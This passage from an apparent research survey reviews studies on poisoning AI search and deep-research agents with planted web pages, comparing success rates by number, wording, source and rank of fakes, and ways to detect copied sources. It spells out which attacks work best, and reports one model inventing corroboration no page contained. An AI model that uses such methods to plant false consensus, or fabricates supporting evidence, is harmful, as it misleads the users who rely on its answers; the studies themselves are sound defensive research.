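Later experiments tested systems that search several times before answering. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which write long reports based on many searches. For each of 100 research tasks, they made up a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. One task asked how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field, and the false conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian had a new setting that solved the problem. The researchers placed up to five of these documents among the genuine web pages that the agent searched. They counted an attack as successful only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

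The tests used two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. With no planted document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did on average. The rate changed little as more were added: 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. One planted document was therefore enough to change the answer in more than half of the tasks, while in about 40% even five were not enough.

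These documents were written as research papers from prestigious institutions, their most persuasive form. When the researchers wrote the same claims as social media posts, the rate with three documents fell from 61.0% to 37.5%.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, attacked forecasts instead of factual answers. Their system searched 17.4 million news articles, read up to ten, and estimated the probability of an event, such as the digital-currency company Tether becoming insolvent in 2025. For 500 questions whose outcomes were already known, the researchers planted articles suggesting that the event would happen and counted how many forecasts rose from below 50% to above it. One article flipped 56% of the forecasts that started below 50%, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%.

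Two controls show that the planted claims caused only part of the change. Running the system again with different random choices moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% line, which is the noise floor. Adding five neutral articles, which gave equal weight to both sides, flipped 30% upwards. The slant of the five planted articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. Lu and Zhang ran the neutral control only with five articles, so the effect of a single article's slant is between 26 points (if one neutral article has as much effect as five) and 44 points (if it has no more effect than noise).

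The forecaster was also easy to influence. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and scored no better on accuracy than if it had answered 50% every time. It scored better without reading any news. A version with more cautious instructions forecast better, but five articles still flipped 77% of its forecasts. The only other model tested, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, is about as small.

### Whether the planted page gets read

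An attacker also has to get the planted page to the model, and some of these experiments test that step more realistically than others. Lu and Zhang had their planted articles compete with real ones, and the search returned 84% of the planted articles. In the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues, with three planted documents available, at least one reached the agent in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. When one did, the agent adopted the false conclusion in its report 51% to 81% of the time.

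Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, used pages that Google already ranked. They noticed that the same Reddit threads and other public discussions kept turning up for differently worded questions on a topic, such as antivirus software or Mexican restaurants near Austin. They intercepted the search results before the agent saw them, so they didn't have to change anything on the live web. If Google had returned one of the chosen pages, they added about 13 words to its search snippet praising a made-up business or product.

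The table gives the results for three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model:

| Agent | Pages altered | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the fake, if reached | Report named the fake, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
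| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

Extra pages help partly because each is another chance to be found, but these chances overlap. If three pages each had an independent 60.6% chance of reaching Co-STORM, at least one would reach it 94% of the time, but the actual figure was 66.1%. The second and third pages came up less often than the first, and a question that doesn't retrieve one Reddit thread on a topic probably tends not to retrieve the others.

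On some topics, the altered text had almost no chance of reaching the agent. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up. In a separate test of 460 varied questions about supplements, the altered text reached the agent 99 times, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the invented compound.

Getting an extra restaurant named is easier than replacing a correct answer, so these figures are not flip numbers. In the Austin example, the report listed the invented restaurant alongside real ones. The experiment also assumes that the comment stays online. In *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, by the technology news site 404 Media, a Reddit spokesperson says the company has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the experiment gives a removal rate. Because Reddit may remove some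 fakes, the 57% to 76% of runs in which a single altered page reached the agent is an upper limit on s, the share of fakes that get through in the earlier cost formula.

### Results on newer models

The choice of model can affect the answer more than the number of planted pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions asking for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the top one or three of ten search results with planted pages, so their figures apply to an attacker whose pages already rank at the top.

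Across several kinds of attack, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product 31.4% of the time on average, GPT-5.4-mini 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. When three planted pages were made to look like independent sources that agreed, the rates were 72.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 52.3% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's answers often noted that the planted pages looked coordinated and drew on other pages instead. GPT-5.4-mini ran few searches, which suggests it relied more on what it had learned in training.

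Resistance on one kind of question did not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues also asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and planted three pages about an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it had also rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in eight of ten cases when no pages were planted. So some of Claude's resistance to fakes may come from a general tendency to reject unfamiliar products.

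In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from several companies with a fixed number of planted pages, an average of five for each invented brand. They counted an agent as fooled only if it had seen a planted page. The agents were worse at recognising false evidence when the same number of pages came with ratings, certificates and user feedback that appeared to back up the claim. An attacker who writes better pages may therefore need fewer of them to change an answer than tests with crude pages suggest.

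There is less evidence on commercial products. Zhu and colleagues gave planted documents directly to Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could also search the web. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document, 54% with three, and between 50% and 56% with four or five. Bi and colleagues mention a March 2026 television investigation that spread fake reviews of an invented fitness tracker, which several chatbots then recommended. This shows that live systems can be fooled, but not how many pages it takes. No experiment has varied the number of planted pages for the flagship models of late 2026.

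### Why the first page does most of the work

The table shows how the success rate grows with the number of planted pages:

| Experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, planted texts among five read | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, open-source agents | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research | 27% | – | 54% | 50–56% | 50–56% | – |
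| Lu and Zhang, forecasts | 56% | – | 70% | – | 74% | 89% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 55% | 77% | – | – | – |

In most rows, one planted page has at least half the effect of five. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception, since the third page added even more than the second. The pages in that test were distinct sources, and repeating one source had almost no effect.

The first planted page may have a large effect because it supplies an answer where there was none. This explanation fits the experiment by Zhu and colleagues well, because it involved a software setting that does not exist. As with the hot-dog championship, there were almost no genuine pages to support any answer.

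A planted page can also change a model's answer when true pages are available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that a model could not answer from memory. Several articles supported each true claim. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the model could keep searching and reading. But the model had to assemble the true answer from several articles, because none contained all of it. It may have chosen the false answer because a single article gave it in full. If so, a false article at the top should reduce accuracy less when many pages state the true answer plainly, as they do for the opening year of the Brooklyn Bridge.

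Planted pages may also work by filling the limited space that the model reads. Space mattered in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, where success rose until planted texts filled all five places. In the forecasting test, too, the planted articles moved the probability further when they made up most of what the model read. But this can't explain the first step. Zhang and colleagues also gave their agents full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, which made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. Even so, 30% to 53% of the reports named the fake once the page had reached the agent.

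The open-source agents in the second row may have levelled off because the tasks differ. If an agent accepts one document's claim on some tasks and rejects it on others, four more documents with the same claim may change few of those decisions. Limited space doesn't explain the levelling off here either, because these agents received ten results per search and ran several searches.

The model might also treat any relevant text as strong evidence. There is good evidence that small models do this. The neutral articles alone flipped 30% of forecasts, well above the noise floor, and Lu and Zhang found that genuine but misleading news led the forecaster astray in the same way. The publisher's name made no difference. The average shift was about 21 percentage points whether they labelled the articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in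 the database. But their system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, so the label may have been lost.

A document's source has some effect on larger systems' answers. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from prestigious institutions and in 8% when they came from obscure ones. The difference was smaller for the open-source agents, which adopted it in 61.0% of reports with prestigious sources and 46.2% with obscure ones.

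An inability to recognise false documents doesn't seem to be the main problem. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each asked to check it with web searches, all judged it misleading. The five included the three models that ran the open-source agents. The same models could therefore recognise a document as false when asked to check it, but still build a report on it when asked to answer a question.

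The agent also adopted the false conclusion more often when the false documents appeared late. It did so in 40.5% of reports when they appeared in the first search results, and in 85.5% when they appeared only after the last search, just before it wrote its report. Its earlier research gave it little protection, but continuing to search after seeing a false document seems to have helped.

The position of a planted page in the results had much less effect. Moving the documents from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the rate only from 66.2% to 64.5%, and Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position either. Lu and Zhang found that forecasts moved by 26 percentage points when a planted article ranked first and by 8 when the highest-ranked planted article was seventh or lower. But they compared different questions instead of moving the same article, and a planted article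 is more likely to rank first when there is little real news on the subject. Their system also read at most ten of the twenty articles it found, so a low-ranked article might not be read at all. Getting a page into the set that the model reads therefore seems to matter far more to an attacker than getting it ranked first.

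## Do language models tell independent sources from copies?

Planting several pages helps an attacker more than planting one only if the model counts them as separate support. A careful reader would give copies of a report little or no extra weight. Researchers have tested whether language models do the same by keeping a claim fixed and varying the number of reports, the names of the outlets and the wording.

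### Three copies instead of one

Metales and colleagues used four models as fact-checkers: Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run locally, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report was a single sentence under the name of an invented newspaper, such as a statement that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The model then had to answer whether the claim was true or false. Ta Tasken doesn't exist, so nothing the model had learned in training could help. With no reports at all, no model accepted more than 1% of the 80 lies in the test. The table gives the percentage that each model accepted when it did see reports:

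| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Five copies, five outlets | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
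| Ten copies, with the same note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

When one report was replaced with three copies under three names, Llama 3.2 changed its answer from false to true on 52 of the 80 lies, and phi4 did so on 55. Neither model changed an answer from true to false. For most of these lies, an attacker would therefore need two or three copies to fool either model. One report was usually enough to fool Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, since 22 answers changed to true and 12 changed to false.

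The models responded to different features of the reports. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlet names and ignored repetition under a single name, while phi4 responded to both. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording, and accepted every lie when three outlets phrased it differently. Different wording is a reasonable clue that sources are independent, because reporters who work separately rarely write identical sentences, but an attacker can have a language model reword a page in seconds.

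Adding "unsure" as a third option did not remove the effect. With that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% of the lies true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded versions. In the original test, all the models accepted true claims and lies about invented people at about the same rate, so the reports were effectively their only evidence. Lies that contradicted well-known facts were less convincing. After three copies, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted only 16% to 31% of them.

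Both small models accepted the lies less often with ten copies than with three. The length of the list doesn't explain this for phi4, which accepted 93% of the lies when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Leaving out answers that were cut off before a verdict raises its ten-copy figure only from 50% to 61%. The drop is also unlikely to come from phi4 inferring that one person wrote everything, as the Bayesian reader does, because a note saying that three copies had one source hardly changed its answers. Llama 3.2 may handle longer lists badly, since it accepted only 40% of the lies when the three copies appeared among unrelated reports.

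### What a warning about copies does

In the last two rows of the table, the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted none of the lies. It had accepted 64% of the lies after a single report, so if it had counted the copies as one source, it should still have accepted about 64%. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person that came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. If so, someone could suppress a true claim by attaching such a note to honest pages.

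When a note described the three different wordings as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's was still 97%. A note falsely saying that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any model. A table that listed the same original story beside each report, with no instructions, lowered acceptance of three copies to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2. Neither the note about rewrites nor the table had much effect on phi4.

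When the three copies appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance of the false claims fell to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55% for phi4, possibly because rival newsrooms seldom publish the same sentence.

### Separating repetition from a majority

Nobody contradicted the lie in those tests, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested contested claims on 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured the effect of the sources as the change in the probability the model gave each answer when each table had a named source.

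Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Between sources of the same type, all the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

The researchers then set social media users against a government agency, with two copies of the users' claim. If a model sides with the users, it may be following the majority of sources, or it may be reacting to text that it has read twice. Three arrangements separate these explanations:

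| Arrangement | Sources for the users' claim | Times the claim appears | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table with both users' names on it | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Nearly all of the effect came from repeating the text. All 13 models switched from the government's claim to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but stayed with the government's when a single table carried both sources' names. A genuine majority therefore had little influence unless each member repeated the claim.

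Asking the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer a prompt with a repeated table as it would without the repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition in the government and social media contest from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

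The tables removed differences in writing style, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first. A model that can reason about its sources might do better.

### Agreement among search results

The 13 newer models in the search experiment by Chen and colleagues faced five kinds of manipulation:

- text hidden in a page's code, where a program can read it but a visitor can't see it
- a search snippet that praises a product the page itself never mentions
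- one page that poses as an authoritative institution
- three pages of different types that agree without citing each other
- a citation chain, in which a review cites a fake authority and a forum post cites both

The first two rarely worked. Hidden text succeeded in 0.3% of cases when it gave the model an instruction and 2.4% when it posed as evidence, and misleading snippets succeeded in 1.2%. The other three did much better. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, for a selection of the models:

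| Model | One fake authority | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
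| Average of all 13 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The citation chain was on average the stronger of the two three-page attacks, even though its review and forum post openly depend on the first page, which should have made it weaker. Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro largely resisted three agreeing pages but accepted the chain in about 30% of cases. The chain started from a fake authority, which may explain part of the difference, but these models clearly did not discount the review and forum post for relying on the first page.

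In Chen and colleagues' test on Gemini 3 Flash, adding distinct pages raised the success rate, but adding copies of one page did not. The distinct pages differed in publisher, type and wording at once, so the test doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

When models were instructed to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, the success rate of three agreeing fake pages fell from 73% to 55% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 34% to 14% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some fakes still passed, as would be expected, since the attacker imitates the independent sources that the instruction requires.

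### Why the studies disagree about repetition

Results are mixed on whether repeating a source sways language models. Repetition alone changed the preferences of all 13 models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but it did not help the attacker on Gemini 3 Flash. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), four copies of one record shifted the decisions of six models by 9 to 52 percentage points. But in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), five copies of a document left the correctness of answers almost unchanged, and paraphrases had little more effect.

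The effect of repetition probably depends partly on whether another claim competes with the repeated one. A model that answers from a single document already relies on it, so more copies change little. When two equally plausible claims compete, a small effect can decide the answer. This would also explain why the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was not swayed by repetition under one outlet's name in the fact-checking test but was among the 13 models swayed by repetition in the contest between tables. The two tests also measured different things. The contest can detect a change in probability that is too small to turn a "false" into a "true" in the fact-checking test.

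The presence of a rival claim can't fully explain the effect of repetition. With no rival claim present, phi4's acceptance still rose from 21% to 62% when it saw three copies from one outlet. Gemini 3 Flash ignored repetition even though its search results also contained genuine pages. The effect also depends on the model, and the evidence for a strong effect of pure repetition comes mainly from small or older open models. Nobody has yet tested the newest commercial models on the three table arrangements.

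The studies agree more about fakes that look different. Three differently worded reports from different outlets persuaded every model in the fact-checking test more often than one report did, and distinct pages raised the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who varies the names and the text doesn't need to know which of the two affects a particular model. The main exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended the attacker's product.

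### When the model knows which reports share a source

A model might overcount copies because it hasn't identified them or because it can't discount them correctly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested the second possibility. They asked models to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, so the models had all the information needed to calculate the exact answer.

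If the three reports from one source agree, their combined weight depends on how correlated they are. They count as three independent reports at a correlation of 0, about 1.7 at 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6 and one at 1. The survey formula for the effective number of sources gives similar values.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol told independent sources from copies almost perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5's estimates were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were in all but one. Paraphrasing a copy barely changed their estimates, because the prompt still identified the original report. Smaller models did much worse. When three reports were fully dependent and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B gave them the weight of 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5.

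The simple rule "count each source once" worked less well than the full information. It made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate whenever a source's reports were partly independent, because they discarded real evidence. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when dependence was strong and less accurate when dependence was weak. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers for dependence with a verbal description on a four-level scale. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Without the numbers, they could hardly have done better, but a web search provides neither the numbers nor the description.

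A model that can use information about independence may not do so when nobody asks for a calculation. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the evidence was independent. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol seems to have relied on the sources' past accuracy instead, since its choice switched every time the researchers swapped two sources' track records. That reliance may have left few cases in which independence could affect its choice.

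### What the text can reveal

Web pages don't come with a list of who copied whom, so a model would have to work it out. Verbatim copying is the easy part. Metales and colleagues examined 150 of the matched pairs behind their finding that 18.9% of sampled news articles were near-copies of an article at another outlet:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
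| Other syndicated material | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from shared standard text such as login pages, and removing it left the 18.9% figure almost unchanged. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed the matches for many articles.

The same program still recognised 92% of reprints after the researchers cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. But it recognised none of the 600 articles that phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had reworded.

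A better clue is what a second article adds. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness, figure or quotation, while a rewrite keeps the original ones. Metales and colleagues therefore flagged an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were new. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 was instructed to add invented details. It caught only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles based on the same source, because journalists who rework an agency story usually add facts of their own.

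None of these methods can link two sites whose owners agree on a lie and then write about it separately, since neither text derives from the other. Someone building a fake consensus from scratch would work this way. The text can still reveal the attack, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as looking coordinated, but a more careful attacker can remove such signs.

Statements about where information came from don't solve the problem either, because an attacker can write those too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight a model gave to evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim.

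Text can therefore provide good evidence of copying, but it can't establish independence. Suppose ten blogs say the footbridge opened in 1913. They could belong to ten local historians who each searched the archives or to one person with ten domain names, and the text could be the same either way. To distinguish these cases, a model would need evidence of where each page's date came from, whether its author could have discovered a mistake, and who controls the site. Agency credits and citations can help when the authors are honest, but for dishonest pages the model needs information that the attacker doesn't write, such as ownership records, independently recorded publication dates and each site's accuracy on other subjects.

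## Is a prominent topic harder to falsify in AI search?

Prominence could protect a topic in three ways. Genuine pages can contradict the fakes that reach the model, the model may have learned the answer in training, and genuine pages can take most of the top-k places, leaving few for fakes. In experiments so far, contradiction has helped surprisingly little, while what the model learned in training seems to help more. Competition for places mainly increases the effort needed for each fake.

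### Genuine pages that contradict the fake

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, ran 1,000 trials on a database of biomedical literature. In each trial, the database held one document with the true answer and one they had planted with a false answer. A search program passed five documents to GPT-4o mini. When the planted document was among the five, the model gave the false answer 78.3% of the time. The researchers then added documents that gave the true answer in different words. With five correct documents in the database, that figure was still 63.0%.

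Since the model read only five documents, the planted one appeared with at most four correct ones. With all four present, a majority vote would never have given the false answer, and a model that picked one of the five documents at random would have given it 20% of the time. Each added correct document divided the odds of the false answer by only about 1.2, whereas each page changed the odds by a factor of four for the Bayesian reader in the footbridge example.

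The test favoured the attacker in some respects. An automated process had repeatedly rewritten the planted document to make it more persuasive, but had not done the same for the correct ones. The correct documents were also variants of a single source rather than independent reports.

A stronger model made a similar mistake in one of two demonstrations. The researchers gave GPT-5 thinking a fake news page about a plane crash in Pennsylvania alongside real coverage. Reuters had reported five injured passengers, while the fake page reported none. The model detected the conflict but favored the fake page, which cited nonexistent official bulletins. Its output suggested that the Reuters report was an early account.

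Letting the model read more documents didn't help either:

| Documents read | Planted document among them | False answer, if the model read it | False answer, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

With a longer list, the planted document reached the model more often but was less persuasive, and the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. The same happened with a simpler attack based on the one by Zou and colleagues, which succeeded in 39% to 40% of trials at every list length.

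### What the model already knows

In the fact-checking test by Metales and colleagues, three of the four models accepted lies that contradicted well-known facts far less often than lies about invented people. This is direct evidence that knowledge protects a model.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found a similar pattern in shopping advice with a benchmark called FORGE. They chose 225 products and services in 15 categories and collected ten Chinese-language search results for each. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text alone. They then gave all ten pages to 12 models and asked for five recommendations. On average, 42.7% of the answers recommended the invented brand, but the rate varied widely between categories:

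| Category | Answers recommending the invented brand |
|---|---|
| Phones and computers | 22.8% |
| Home appliances | 30.0% |
| Camping gear | 32.8% |
| Clothing | 48.9% |
| Skincare | 56.7% |
| Supplements | 60.0% |
| Restaurants | 81.7% |

The order was the same in a smaller English test, with 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco.

Luo and Chen attribute the differences to how well the models know the real brands. To test this, they asked six open models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how much the lists overlapped. If two models each name five brands and have three in common, the overlap is three out of seven different brands, or 0.43. Across the 15 categories, the invented brand did worse where the lists overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.65.

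That correlation accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories, but some of it may come from genuine pages that agree with each other rather than from the models' knowledge. Where a few brands dominate a market, the search results also tend to name the same brands repeatedly. In a closer analysis of four models, the number of different real brands in the pages predicted the results slightly better than how closely a model's own list matched the other models' lists.

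Another comparison suggests that real brands on the page help models resist the attack. When the researchers inserted a paragraph praising the invented brand and left the real brands on the page, the attack worked in 25% of cases. Replacing the main brand worked in 38% of the same cases, and replacing the whole page with a fake review worked in 78%. But the inserted paragraph also mentioned the invented brand less often, which may explain some of the difference. And on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, inserting the paragraph worked better than replacing the main brand.

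These results cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect record in the search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues. In FORGE, Claude recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of its answers, including every answer about restaurants. Gemini 3 Flash, which had often recommended the attacker's product in the earlier experiment, had the lowest rate in FORGE, 13.3%. Claude may have done worse because the altered pages were real apart from one name, so they didn't look coordinated. When the researchers used full fake reviews instead, Claude's rate fell from 47% to 24%, while every other model's rate rose.

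### From one altered page to ten

Luo and Chen also varied the number of altered pages, starting from the top of the list. This test covered six open models and three categories of electronics and appliances, where the models knew the brands relatively well. The averages were:

| Altered pages among the ten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers recommending the invented brand | 13% | 25% | 36% | 50% | 62% | 78% |

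One altered page had about a quarter of the effect of five, compared with at least half in most of the earlier experiments. Many of the fakes in those experiments had no genuine rival, whereas an invented phone brand competes with brands that are in the model's training data and that the other pages recommend. This suggests that a single fake is much less effective on a prominent topic, but that several can still succeed. The most resistant model, Qwen3.6-27B, recommended the invented brand in only 44% of its answers even when the researchers had altered all ten pages.

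A single altered page worked 13% of the time when it ranked first in the list and between 1% and 4% of the time at each lower rank. Zhu and colleagues found that position had almost no effect, but their agents ran several searches and their false conclusions had few genuine ones to compete with.

Lower-ranked pages mattered much more in combination. Altering the pages at ranks 1, 2 and 3 together succeeded 36% of the time, compared with the roughly 18% expected if each page had worked independently. The models probably treated the pages as corroborating each other, although each alteration also removed a real brand that might have competed with the invented one.

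Some models made up further corroboration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical forums often recommend an invented brand of screen protector, although none of the altered pages had claimed this. Answers that recommended an invented brand contained this kind of language 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that did not recommend one.

### The price of a place in the top ten

If a model reads ten pages, an attacker needs at most ten places among them, however prominent the topic is. Prominence can still make each place harder to get, because the fakes have to outrank stronger pages.

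An example with three bridges shows how large the difference could be. It makes these assumptions:

- The model reads ten pages and gives the answer that most of them state.
- Every genuine page gives the true opening year.
- PageRank alone decides the order of the pages, and the attacker builds a separate link farm for each fake, with no links from outside.
- The numbers of genuine pages and their ranks are invented.

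| Topic | Genuine pages | Fakes the model must read | Rank each fake must match, as a multiple of the average | Pages to build, including farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-town footbridge | 3 | 4 | none | 4 |
| Regional bridge | 200 | 6 | 10 | 132 |
| Brooklyn Bridge | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000 | about 13,000 |
| Brooklyn Bridge, if the model knows the year | 1,000,000 | 8 | 100,000 | about 1.7 million |

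The three genuine pages about the footbridge leave seven places free, so the attacker needs to publish only four fakes to outnumber them. For the other bridges, the attacker needs six of the ten places, so each fake has to outrank the fifth-best genuine page. The Brooklyn Bridge has 5,000 times as many genuine pages as the regional bridge, and the attacker has to build about 100 times as many pages, but the model still has to read only six fakes.

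In the last row, the model's own knowledge counts as much as four genuine pages. The attacker then needs eight places and has to outrank the third-best page. The two extra places make the attack about 130 times as expensive, because I assumed the top few pages on a famous topic are far stronger than the rest. If the model's knowledge counted as much as ten pages, even ten fakes would not be enough.

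The example probably overstates the difficulty, because an attacker can post on a page that already ranks well. In the search results that Luo and Chen collected, 52% of first-place pages were on forums, blogs and other sites where anyone can post, compared with 19% of those in fourth to tenth place. First place, where a single altered page worked best, was therefore also the position most often open to public posting. These were searches for shopping advice, however, and a search for a bridge's opening year might return fewer forums.

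### Data voids inside famous subjects

In a 2019 report on search engines, the Microsoft researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, which are topics on which the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" (quoted in Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). A search engine still returns whatever it can find, so an unreliable page can reach the top without having to outrank a good one.

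A very prominent subject can contain many data voids, which are questions that few reliable sources address. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tests chatbots on false claims, asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organizations had covered extensively. All but DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a Russian claim that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in January 2025. The Danish military said it had no such instructor.

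The pilot didn't exist, so nobody had written about him before. An attacker can create a data void inside a famous subject by inventing a specific detail, and the void lasts until someone publishes a correction. The model's training doesn't help much either if the supposed event is recent.

Voids also depend on language. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Russian propaganda sites in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where fewer reliable sources compete with the propaganda.

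### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers, and one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network is flooding the web to influence chatbots, a tactic called LLM grooming.

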